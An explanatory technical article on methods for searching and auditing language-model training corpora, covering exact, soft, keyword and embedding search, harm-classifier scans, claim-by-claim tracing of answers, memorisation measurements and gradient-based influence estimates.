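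One remedy needs only the exact index. Infini-gram lets a user join phrases with AND and OR, for example to find passages that contain "Space Needle" near either "exposition" or "World's Fair". By default the phrases can be up to 100 tokens apart, and the user can raise the limit to 1,000. But the user has to guess the wording, and the results for common phrases are unreliable. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, when a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine checks a random sample of them and estimates the total, so a search such as "birds AND oil" may return zero.

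Keyword ranking removes the need to specify phrases. The classic formula, TF-IDF, scores a document by adding up a weight for each word in the query:

weight = occurrences in the document × log(total documents / documents containing the word)

In a collection of a billion pages, each occurrence of a word found in half of them adds only 0.3 to a page's score, using base-10 logarithms, while each occurrence of a word found in only a thousand adds 6. A page that contains "Needle" and "exposition" therefore ranks far above one that shares only "the" and "built" with the query. BM25 refines this scoring so that each repetition of a word counts for less than the one before, and long documents get no advantage from their length.

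Keyword ranking finds pages that contain the query's distinctive words in any order. It misses pages that use synonyms instead, and it can't distinguish "the tower outlasted the fair" from "the fair outlasted the tower". It needs no specialised hardware, but it usually relies on an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) points out that the time to search such an index grows with the frequency of the rarest word in the query, so a query made entirely of common words is slow in a very large corpus.

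SoftMatcha 2 is their own search tool, and it keeps the word order while allowing individual words to vary. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. The cosine similarity *c* of two words is 1 if their vectors point the same way and lower if they differ. For two phrases of equal length, the tool combines the similarities of the word pairs like this:

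similarity = 1 − log₁₀₀₀₀(1 + Σ(10000^(1−*c*) − 1))

When SoftMatcha 2 compares two phrases, the least similar pair of words has the most influence on the phrases' similarity score. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" then have a similarity of 0.62, just below the weaker pair's. SoftMatcha 2 also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for words that carry more information.

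If each word in a ten-word query had 20 acceptable substitutes, there would be about 10 trillion phrases to look up. SoftMatcha 2 avoids looking up most of them by building candidates one word at a time. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists acceptable substitutes for "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each of these with substitutes for "gold", discards every two-word phrase that never occurs, and repeats the process for "medal". With this and two related shortcuts, the number of lookups grew by a factor of 2.3 for each additional word, compared with 5.2 without them.

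Yoneda and colleagues tested the tool on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages with about 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | infini-gram | SoftMatcha 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index size | 9.9 TB, without the text | 21.6 TB, with the text |
| Time to build the index | 61.2 hours | 53.8 hours |
| Exact search, 95% finished within | 11 ms | 0.34 ms |
| Soft search, 95% finished within | Not available | 278 ms |

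Infini-gram mini was slower, with 95% of its exact searches finishing within 152 milliseconds on a fifth of the corpus. The team gave up waiting for it to index the full corpus.

In one of their example searches, exact matching finds the 838 occurrences of "olympics gold medalist" in the corpus but misses the 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist", without the first *s*. But soft matching also brings in text with a different meaning. It rated "olympics silver medalist" as closer to the query than "olympic gold medallist", although the difference between gold and silver matters far more than spelling to someone checking a fact.

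Soft matching helped less in a test on exam questions. Yoneda and colleagues checked whether FineWeb-Edu contained any of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching flagged 36 more. The team inspected those 36 by hand and confirmed 29, of which 18 were lightly reworded copies and 11 were the same question with different numbers. Nobody knows how many copies both methods missed. SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would miss a question rewritten from scratch.

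Embedding search can find even a paraphrase that shares no important words with the answer. A neural network converts each passage into one vector that represents its overall meaning, and the program looks for passages whose vectors are close to the query's. A single vector summarises a passage only coarsely, so a page about the Eiffel Tower and the 1889 World's Fair could end up close to one about the Space Needle and the 1962 fair. To save time, most systems also search for the nearest vectors only approximately, so they can miss a good match.

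Shao, He and colleagues (2024) showed that the technique works at this scale in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, where they used it to supply language models with relevant passages. The storage is also manageable. Cutting 4.6 trillion tokens into 256-token passages would produce 18 billion vectors, which would take about 28 terabytes at 768 two-byte numbers each. The full infini-gram index for the same text takes about 32 terabytes, at seven bytes per token. The main extra requirement is running a neural network over the whole corpus.

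More elaborate search methods don't always do much better than BM25. Yoneda and colleagues report that SoftMatcha 2 scored 84.3 on a test of recognising paraphrases, compared with 82.8 for BM25 and 65.5 for exact matching. People judged BM25 about as good as embeddings for ranking documents in OLMoTrace, and Liu's team chose it because it runs without graphics processors (GPUs).

It makes sense to trace a reworded fact by collecting candidates with keyword and embedding searches, then having a person or a language model check which ones state the fact. Exact and soft matching are better for finding more copies of a known passage, because they return every match that meets a fixed standard. Keyword and embedding searches return a ranked list, so someone has to decide how far down to read.

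### Scanning for harmful documents

All these searches start from a particular piece of text, which an auditor who wants to know what sensitive content a corpus contains may not have. A classifier scan instead runs a small model over every document and scores each one for harmfulness.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scanned part of Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. They took a random selection with about 1.15 trillion tokens and scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). The scan took about 579 GPU-hours. After removing duplicates, they obtained these results:

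| Score | Share of documents |
| --- | --- |
| 0, safe | 77.4% |
| 1, minimal | 9.7% |
| 2, mild | 8.2% |
| 3, moderate | 2.7% |
| 4, significant | 1.0% |
| 5, severe | 1.0% |

Minder and colleagues treated the 4.7% of documents that scored 3 or above as harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model from Anthropic, rescore a sample. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, Claude rated 2.7% severe and 61% benign (a score of 0 or 1). Typical false alarms included web domain records, spam written for search engines, source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely. Claude also lowered the scores of 85% of the documents rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4.

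The 4.7% figure therefore counts what the classifier flagged, and most of those flags would prove wrong on review. Errors on this scale are hard to avoid when the target is rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 is severe, and a classifier catches all of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million documents, it would flag 100 severe ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

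If the sample was typical, about one document in 3,700 was both flagged as severe and confirmed. In a corpus of billions of documents, that would still be hundreds of thousands. The real number could be higher or lower, since the second judge was also an AI model and nobody checked its verdicts against human judgments. More importantly, the audit only covered documents with scores of 3 or more, so it doesn't show how many harmful documents scored lower. A technical paper could score low, for example, if it described hazardous details in plain scientific prose, without any of the vocabulary that a general harm classifier is built to detect.

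Minder and colleagues used the scores to choose documents for which a model would write short moral reflections, so a false alarm led only to a reflection on a harmless page, which did little damage. A developer who deleted every flagged document, however, would lose a lot of harmless text, including the safety data sheets. An auditor can use a scan like this as a first pass to reduce billions of documents to a set that a stronger model can read.

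### What anyone can search in late 2026

Public tools for searching training data are fairly new. In 2023, the ROOTS search tool made the multilingual corpus behind the BLOOM model searchable, and What's In My Big Data let users count and search text in several open corpora. Infini-gram and its successor now cover the largest publicly searchable collections. SoftMatcha 2 has a public demonstration on a smaller English corpus of about 100 billion tokens.

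| Corpus | Size | Search service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All training data for OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 4.61 trillion tokens | infini-gram, OLMoTrace |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.60 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| The Pile (training set) | 383 billion tokens | infini-gram |
| C4 (training set) | 198 billion tokens | infini-gram |
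| Common Crawl, first three months of 2025 | Part of a 46-terabyte collection | infini-gram mini |

Infini-gram also has complete indexes for two other Ai2 models, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE. The indexes for these two models and OLMo 2 32B Instruct cover post-training data as well as pretraining data. The other corpora in the table are mostly pretraining text. The Pile is still useful because many memorisation studies have used Pythia, a family of small models from 2023 that was trained on it.

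The training data of the newest fully open models is harder to search. Besides OLMo 2 and OLMoE, the fully open models include Ai2's Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Stanford's Marin, the Swiss model Apertus and the small Olmicro models. Infini-gram's documentation lists no index for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Olmo 3 "integrates with OlmoTrace", according to an Ai2 announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in November 2025, so users can still trace its answers in the Ai2 Playground, the institute's public chat site. OLMoTrace is less flexible than an open index because it looks up only what the model has written.

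The main services were still in use in the second half of 2026. In its August newsletter, Ai2 (2026) reported that a group at Stony Brook University was using infini-gram to find earlier sources for the language in books flagged as AI-written. The same newsletter announced an addition to the Playground, which Ai2 still linked to on 30 November.

Much of the software is also public. Liu and colleagues released the core of OLMoTrace under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and developers can apply it to any model whose full training data they can access. Infini-gram has a Python package for building new indexes, and Yoneda and colleagues have published the code for SoftMatcha 2. The finished indexes for infini-gram mini are available for download through its *API Endpoint* documentation. These tools also make sensitive content easier to find. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could expose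 personal information and toxic text in the training data, and they tested it for such problems before release.

Researchers can build their own index if nobody has published the one they need. The largest Olmicro model trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, according to Ai2, which has released the data. An index of that data, consisting of a suffix array and the text, would take up about 37 terabytes at seven bytes per token. One large server could build it in about eight days at the speed infini-gram's developers reported.

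## What a match shows and what a missing match shows

Whether a search finds documents or not, an auditor still has to decide what the result means for the model's answer. Most answers contain several claims, and the auditor has to check each one separately because the training corpus may contain all of one claim, part of another and nothing about a third.

### One answer, claim by claim

An OLMo model wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and this example adds a hypothetical next sentence, "Workers finished it in December 1961, about four months before the opening." The procedure below combines parts of several published methods, none of them designed for hazardous knowledge.

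The auditor first splits the answer into claims. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), on false statements by AI research assistants, gives workable rules. A claim should be a single fact that someone could verify, and it should make sense without the rest of the answer. Two independent facts joined by "and" become two claims, but a complex sentence stays whole if cutting it would separate a clause from its subject. The example gives three claims:

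1. The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair.
2. Workers finished the Space Needle in December 1961.
3. Workers finished the Space Needle about four months before the fair opened.

Making a claim self-contained changes some of the model's own words. The method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) copies each claim word for word, because a paraphrase can correct a mistake without anyone noticing. But "Workers finished it in December 1961" is of little use alone, because nobody can tell what "it" is. The auditor can keep both versions, using the original wording for exact searches and the self-contained one for everything else.

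The auditor next runs the exact search. It succeeds for the first claim, because OLMoTrace found the model's sentence in the training data. Suppose it finds nothing for the other two, even for shorter phrases such as "finished in December 1961".

The auditor then searches for other wordings. The fair's official name was the Century 21 Exposition, and some pages may use only that name. Soft matching would not connect it to "World's Fair", because Yoneda and colleagues' tool compares single words. The auditor has to supply the second name, or hope that an embedding search finds pages about the same event. Suppose these searches find one page saying that the tower was ready for the exposition before the new year, and another saying that the exposition opened on 21 April 1962.

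Finally, the auditor reads the documents and grades each claim.

| Claim | Exact wording | Other wordings | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built for the 1962 World's Fair | Found | Not needed | Stated |
| Finished in December 1961 | No match | One page says "before the new year" | Partly stated |
| Finished about four months before the opening | No match | Two pages give rough dates, neither gives the interval | Not found |

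Only the exact match in the first row comes from a real search. The documents behind the other two rows are invented. The model could have inferred the interval in the third claim from the two pages, or learned it from a page that the searches missed.

Graders have to avoid filling gaps from their own knowledge. If the only page about the tower's purpose used the fair's official name, a grader who knows both names might mark the first claim as "stated". It should be marked "partly stated", because the model would have had to learn the fair's other name elsewhere. The grade affects whether the answer looks like fact recall or composition.

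Language models can do much of the work of splitting answers into claims and grading them, with some errors. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 in *HALoGEN* to break summaries and simplified texts into facts and judge whether the source text supported each one. When they checked 100 facts from each task by hand, they agreed with 91% and 92% of GPT-3.5's judgments. If 9% of grades are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten grades are correct for an answer with ten claims is only 39%.

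*HALoGEN* comes closest to the whole procedure. Ravichander and colleagues collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models, split them into individual claims and identified the false ones. They then searched training corpora for some of these to see whether the corpora contained the false claim, the correct one or neither. For example, when a model gave a US senator the wrong college, they looked for documents that mentioned both the senator and that college, and checked whether any of ten such documents supported the false claim.

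Llama models often named the wrong college even though C4 contained a Wikipedia article with the right one. C4 is a public web corpus used as a proxy for the models' undisclosed training data. If it is a good proxy, a model can fail to recall a fact even when a document in its training data states it.

That work traced false answers. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have traced hazardous answers claim by claim, so it is unknown what share of the claims in such answers are stated in the training documents.

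### Matches that mislead

Ravichander and colleagues also looked at programs that import nonexistent software packages. An OLMo model produced 73 such package names, 28 of which appeared in Dolma, its training corpus. The model may have learned those 28 names from documents containing the same mistakes.

The researchers read a sample of the documents for OLMo and seven other models. The invented package names did appear in the corpus, but often not as names of public packages. Some belonged to a file inside somebody's own project, some to a function within a real package, and some to programs in another language. One name OLMo invented was `your_project_directory`, which looks like a placeholder that readers of a tutorial are meant to replace.

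A match can also cover nearly all of a claim and miss the part that matters. Yoneda and colleagues give the example of a mathematics test question that asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. Their soft search found a web page with almost the same question, but with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19. A model could learn from the page how to solve the problem, but the page doesn't contain the answer. A near-match like this would be no evidence that a model had seen a particular telephone number or date.

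A page that contains the exact question may still lack the answer. *Infini-gram mini* reports that a large majority, but not all, of the test questions it found in web text appeared with the correct answer.

The display can also mislead, because OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches into one highlight. In the ten-word example, it could highlight all of the false sentence "the fair opened in october", although no document contains that sentence.

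Reading the documents guards against all these errors, but many of the documents will be irrelevant. GPT-4o judged only 55.1% of the first five documents OLMoTrace displayed for each conversation to be relevant. Liu and colleagues say users should not treat the displayed documents as supporting evidence or citations. Even a document that states the claim may not have caused the model's answer.

### How often ordinary output contains a long match

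Long matches are stronger evidence of memorisation, but models rarely produce them in response to ordinary prompts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. Its framework, PropMe, compares this with what the same models reproduce when prompted with the openings of training documents.

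Barmina and colleagues tested three fully open models, none of them trained as an assistant. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on an openly licensed English corpus. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish. The third model was the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They checked DFM Decoder against the English and Danish corpora separately, which made four pairs of model and corpus. For each pair, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens under each of five conditions, for a total of 200,000.

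Two of the conditions used ordinary sentences, one taking them from a public collection of everyday sentences by volunteers and the other from sources that resembled the training data but were not in it. The researchers removed any sentence that appeared whole in the corpus, so that none could open a memorised passage.

To trace the outputs, they wrote SimpleTrace, which follows OLMoTrace's method but handles large batches. They had to rebuild the method from its published description because they found that the public code was only a wrapper for infini-gram. They also had to index Dolma 3, which took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours and produced a 52-terabyte index. SimpleTrace merges overlapping matches only if the combined text occurs in the corpus, so it avoids the false highlight described above. It also lets a match run past the end of a sentence, which keeps code and lists in one piece.

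This table shows the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training corpus:

| Prompt | Comma | DFM Decoder, English corpus | DFM Decoder, Danish corpus | OLMo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
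| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

When prompted with ordinary sentences, the model produced a long match with the training data in 0.4% to 2.8% of outputs, compared with 9.0% to 13.6% when prompted with the openings of training documents. Given those openings, it produced the next 50 tokens of the same document only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so comparing each output only with the document its prompt came from would have missed them.

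Many of the unprompted matches that Barmina and colleagues examined were code or formulaic text, so the high match rates without a prompt are less alarming than they look. They examined 100 matched outputs for each model and condition, choosing complete matches first and then the longest partial ones. About half of Comma's unprompted matches were licences and code, and many of the rest came from templated pages. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 were coding exercises and code. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers, such as auctions and probate summonses.

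Boilerplate does not explain all the long matches. The researchers also counted only those whose first 50 tokens occurred exactly once in the corpus. Such a match still appeared in 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% of its outputs when it was prompted with the opening of a training document. A model can therefore reproduce rare text without being asked for it.

A short match is very weak evidence of memorisation. The ordinary sentences used as prompts averaged 11 to 15 tokens, and none occurred whole in the training data. But their longest matches with it averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, more than half the sentence. Any plain sentence will match a trillion-token corpus to about this extent.

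Exact matching alone can therefore rarely show whether an ordinary answer was memorised or generalised. In this experiment, at least 97% of outputs that followed an ordinary sentence had no long match. The model may have reworded a document, combined several or written something new, and the search does not show which. When an output did have a long match, the copied passage could be a licence notice unrelated to the claim in question.

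The exact rates may not apply to chat assistants, because further training could make copying more or less common. The prompts were not real user questions. Barmina and colleagues also did not use a matched comparison to calibrate the 50-token threshold.

### Matches that a search misses

A document can contain everything the model needed and still share no long string with the answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded versions of test questions, using embeddings to collect candidates and a language model to judge them. For example, one test question required a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists), and a training document contained a function that did the same job with different code and variable names.

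Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the filters that developers use to keep test questions out of training data on the pairs they had found. These filters look mainly for shared strings, and the best one caught 6.5% of the pairs from CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. On MBPP, a set of simpler Python exercises, all the filters together caught 0.57%. These figures do not apply directly to facts, because the researchers also counted a training document as a match if it solved a more general problem. But they show that an exact search may find very few of the documents that express the same content in different words.

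Changing names in code is enough to make its source harder to find. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) cut fragments from known program files and renamed some of the words in them, as a model might when it adapts code to a user's project. Each word of more than three letters that appeared at least three times in a fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string. They then measured how highly OLMoTrace ranked the original file among 100,000 candidates.

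They compared it with their own two-stage method, which first uses an embedding search to pick 100 candidates. The second stage cuts the code into overlapping five-character pieces, converts each piece into a number and keeps a selection of those numbers as a fingerprint. It then ranks the candidates by how much their fingerprints overlap with the fragment's. Renaming a variable changes only the pieces that overlap the name, so most of the fingerprint stays the same.

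Each score below is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct file. A method that always ranked the correct file first would score 100%, and one that always ranked it second would score 50%.

| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | Two-stage method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which rarely contained a renamed word. Longer fragments contained more names, and each new name split a match in two, leaving short strings that many files share. OLMoTrace still improved as fragments grew, so renaming made exact tracing less effective but did not prevent it.

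Gurioli and colleagues call this test preliminary, and the comparison was probably uneven. They say the fragments they gave OLMoTrace were renamed, but that they applied the renaming step only half the time in the main tests of their own method. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points, since raising the chance of renaming each word from 10% to 60% lowered their method's average score by only 4 points.

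Translation makes a source even harder to find. Without a prompt, DFM Decoder wrote mostly in Danish. Barmina and colleagues found a long match for 11% of these outputs in the Danish corpus, but for only 1.9% in the English corpus. An auditor who had indexed only the English text would have mistaken most of the copied passages for new writing.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to compare a model's moral judgements in several languages with its training data, and found little word-for-word overlap in any of them. Most of the overlap was in the reasoning around a judgement rather than the judgement itself. The paper presents this as evidence against a simple account in which the model repeats memorised verdicts. That is reasonable for verdicts repeated word for word, but the search would not have found a verdict that the model learned in one language and expressed in another.

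The same formula can be written in many ways. OLMoTrace matched one step of a competition problem because the model's output and a training document used the same typesetting code for the number of ways to choose four things from ten. A textbook that printed "C(10, 4) = 210", or gave the same fact in a sentence, would not have matched. Text extracted from a scanned page can also fail to match if it has lost its superscripts or if a number is split across two lines.

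A text index cannot find a table that exists only as an image. This matters only for models that also train on images, because a model trained only on text could not have learned from the image either.

### The arithmetic of absence

Suppose tests have shown that a search finds 60% of the documents that state a given kind of claim. If the corpus contains one such document, the search misses it 40% of the time. If it contains *n* of them and each miss is independent of the others, then

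probability of missing all of them = (1 − 0.6)ⁿ

If two documents contain the fact, the chance that the search misses both is 16%. If five do, the chance that it misses them all is about 1%. An empty result is therefore good evidence that the fact isn't widely repeated in the training data, but weak evidence that it doesn't appear there at all.

The effect of an empty search on an auditor's beliefs depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. Suppose the auditor thought it equally likely that the corpus stated the claim in exactly one document or in none, and that the search had a 40% chance of missing a document. After an empty search, the chance that the document is there falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%. If the two possibilities had been five documents or none, with independent misses, the chance that the documents are there would fall to 1%. Sensitive details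 are more likely to resemble the first case, since few pages may mention them.

Misses are often not independent, however. Five pages may all copy one press release, and if that release only uses the name "Century 21 Exposition", a search for "World's Fair" will miss all five. The chance of missing all five is then the same as the chance of missing one, which is 40%, rather than the 1% it would be if the misses were independent.

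In a less extreme case, half of all claims are easy to search for, with a 90% chance of finding each document, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, but the chance of missing all five documents for a randomly chosen claim is now (0.1⁵ + 0.7⁵) / 2, or about 8%. Almost all of that comes from the hard claims, and an auditor may not know which claims are hard.

Running several searches helps less when they catch the same pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues tried five filters on the CodeForces pairs, and the filters caught 0.09%, 0.78%, 5.83%, 6.09% and 6.52%. Together they caught 10.87%, compared with about 18% if they had worked independently, because several of them look for shared strings and catch the same pairs. An embedding search and an exact search fail for different reasons, so combining them should help more than combining two exact searches.

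An auditor can estimate the 60% figure by collecting documents known to state certain claims and counting how many the search finds. The result holds only for documents like those in the test. When Barmina and colleagues took 360 passages directly from the training data, SimpleTrace retrieved the source document for 357 of them and documents with identical text for the other three. These passages were exact copies, so the test doesn't measure how many paraphrases the tool would find.

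Someone who checks too few search results will miss matching documents that the search found. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked only the closest candidate for each CodeForces problem, they found a reworded version in the training data for 28% of problems. When they checked the closest 100, the figure rose to 76%. Someone who checked only the first result would have reported "not found" for nearly two-thirds of the problems that had a match.

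Searching only a sample of the corpus is riskier still. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a random 1% of its pretraining data, and found no reworded versions of questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. This is informative about the post-training data but much less so about the pretraining data, because a single document had a 99% chance of being missed by the sample, and five independent documents had a 95% chance of all being missed. The pretraining data would need to contain about 300 such documents for a random 1% sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

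## Testing whether the documents caused the knowledge

As Liu and colleagues warn, a document that OLMoTrace retrieves may not have caused the model's answer. Under the usual counterfactual definition, a set of documents caused a model's knowledge if the model would lack that knowledge after training on everything else. The direct test is to delete the documents, train a new model on the rest and ask it the same question.

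Deleting only some of the documents that state a fact can give a misleading result. Suppose that two pages in a corpus give the month in which workers finished the Space Needle, and that a model can learn the month from either one. Deleting either page alone makes no difference, but deleting both stops the model from learning the month. An auditor who tested the pages one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The test should usually cover every document that states the fact, including paraphrases, so it depends on the searches described earlier to find them.

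Chance can also mislead the auditor. Training involves randomness, such as in the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same text can differ on a fact that few pages mention. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the measured effect of deleting a single example depends heavily on this randomness.

Deleting text can also hurt a model because less text remains. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a study of whether models carry facts over from English to Persian, controls for this. One version of its Persian training data omits every sentence that mentions both halves of a fact, such as Einstein and physics, in any of their Persian forms. A stricter version omits every sentence that mentions Einstein at all. The control version omits randomly chosen sentences but keeps all those that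 mention the people and things in the test. If models trained on the first two versions lose more accuracy than a model trained on the control, the missing facts are the likely reason.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a model once for each of the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's corpus, so an influence estimate uses the finished model to approximate the results of retraining.

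The calculation starts from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a text. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how fast the loss would rise if someone nudged that weight upwards. The basic formula is

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

where *z* is a training document, *q* is a question together with the model's answer, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. H is the Hessian, a table that records the curvature of the training loss, or how firmly the corpus as a whole holds the weights in place in each direction.

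By the end of training, the gradients from all the documents should roughly cancel. Deleting *z* removes its gradient from the sum, which shifts the final weights by about H⁻¹∇L(*z*) divided by the number of documents. The dot product of this shift and ∇L(*q*) estimates the change in loss on the answer. A large positive score means that the answer would become less probable without *z*.

An example with two weights shows why the curvature matters. Suppose the answer's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 5). Comparing the gradients directly, using dot products, gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 5. But if the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second, the corpus constrains the second weight ten times more strongly. Dividing by the curvature leaves A's score at 2 and reduces B's to 5/10 = 0.5, so A is the more influential document.

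For a model with 8 billion weights, a single document's gradient fills 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used random projection to compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. Their index for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. At that rate, OLMo 2's corpus would need about 760 terabytes, compared with about 32 for an infini-gram index. Obtaining the gradients also requires running the model forwards and backwards over the whole corpus, which takes about as much computation as training on it once. *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing gradients as a bottleneck that remains even after researchers have simplified the Hessian.

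Several methods simplify this calculation. GradSim leaves out the curvature and compares gradients directly, as in the first half of the two-weight example. K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time, using much smaller tables. Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary across examples. It also scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages tend to rank highest.

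Even an exact calculation would only approximate the effect of retraining, because the formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop earlier. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. *STRIDE* (2026) reports a test of how well such estimates predict the effects of training on different subsets of the data. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters, an early gradient method called TracIn achieved a correlation of only 0.11, where 1 would be perfect. The method *STRIDE* proposes did better, but TracIn's low score shows that an auditor should put little weight on an influence ranking alone.

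### Text that states a fact and text that changes the answer

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, the keyword formula, on 5,415 facts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 so they could search every passage in its training data. A second model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

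| | BM25 | TrackStar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts with a passage stating them among the top ten results | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average of 1 divided by the rank of the first such passage | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one step on a top-ten passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

Although keyword search was much better at finding text that states a fact, TrackStar was better at finding text that changes the model's answer. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, while the sentences that the dataset listed as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

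TrackStar sometimes gives its top rank to a passage about a different subject. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it gave Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor in California who was also called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model may be guessing from associations, such as those between names and nationalities. If so, no document supplied the fact, even though the answer is correct.

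The extra training step measures something slightly different from the counterfactual, because it adds a passage at the end of training, when the model may already know the fact well. If the model originally learned the fact from a page, training on that page again could change little, and the page would score low. Chang and colleagues saw a related pattern for the most common facts, where fewer of the top passages stated the fact. They suggest that the model had learned these facts early. They also found that more of the passages TrackStar selected stated the fact as models grew and trained for longer.

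Later comparisons do not all favour keyword search. *DATE-LM* (2025) altered the labels in its training data so that questions and their sources no longer shared the words that linked them, and influence methods then found the sources more often than BM25 did. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why such studies conflict. They further trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and changed one property of the training documents at a time.

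With one document per fact, an influence method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced its recovery to almost zero. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45% as the number of documents grew. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because the invented function names were distinctive. The earlier conflict therefore comes at least partly from the test data. Keyword search easily finds sources that share a rare name with the answer, but finding other sources may require a different method.

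Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the gradient itself. If the model gives a word probability *p*, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is an alternative to the usual loss, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct token. When *p* is 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only 1% the size of the alternative's, so a token that the model has learned almost perfectly has little effect on the score. Averaging over the whole document then further dilutes the effect of the few tokens that carry the fact. In one experiment, a simple gradient method had a recall of 1%. Switching to the log-odds raised it to 35%, counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. This weakness of the usual loss is a particular problem for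 studies of memorisation, because models predict memorised text with confidence.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of deleting training sentences. They trained small GPT-2-style models on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with and without the sentences that supported facts the full model had learned. They deleted sentences naming both halves of a fact and, for less common names, sentences naming only one half. The test covered 3,221 facts for which the corpus had at least ten sentences naming both halves. The full model had learned 20.5% of these facts, and the filtered model's share was only 3.2 percentage points lower.

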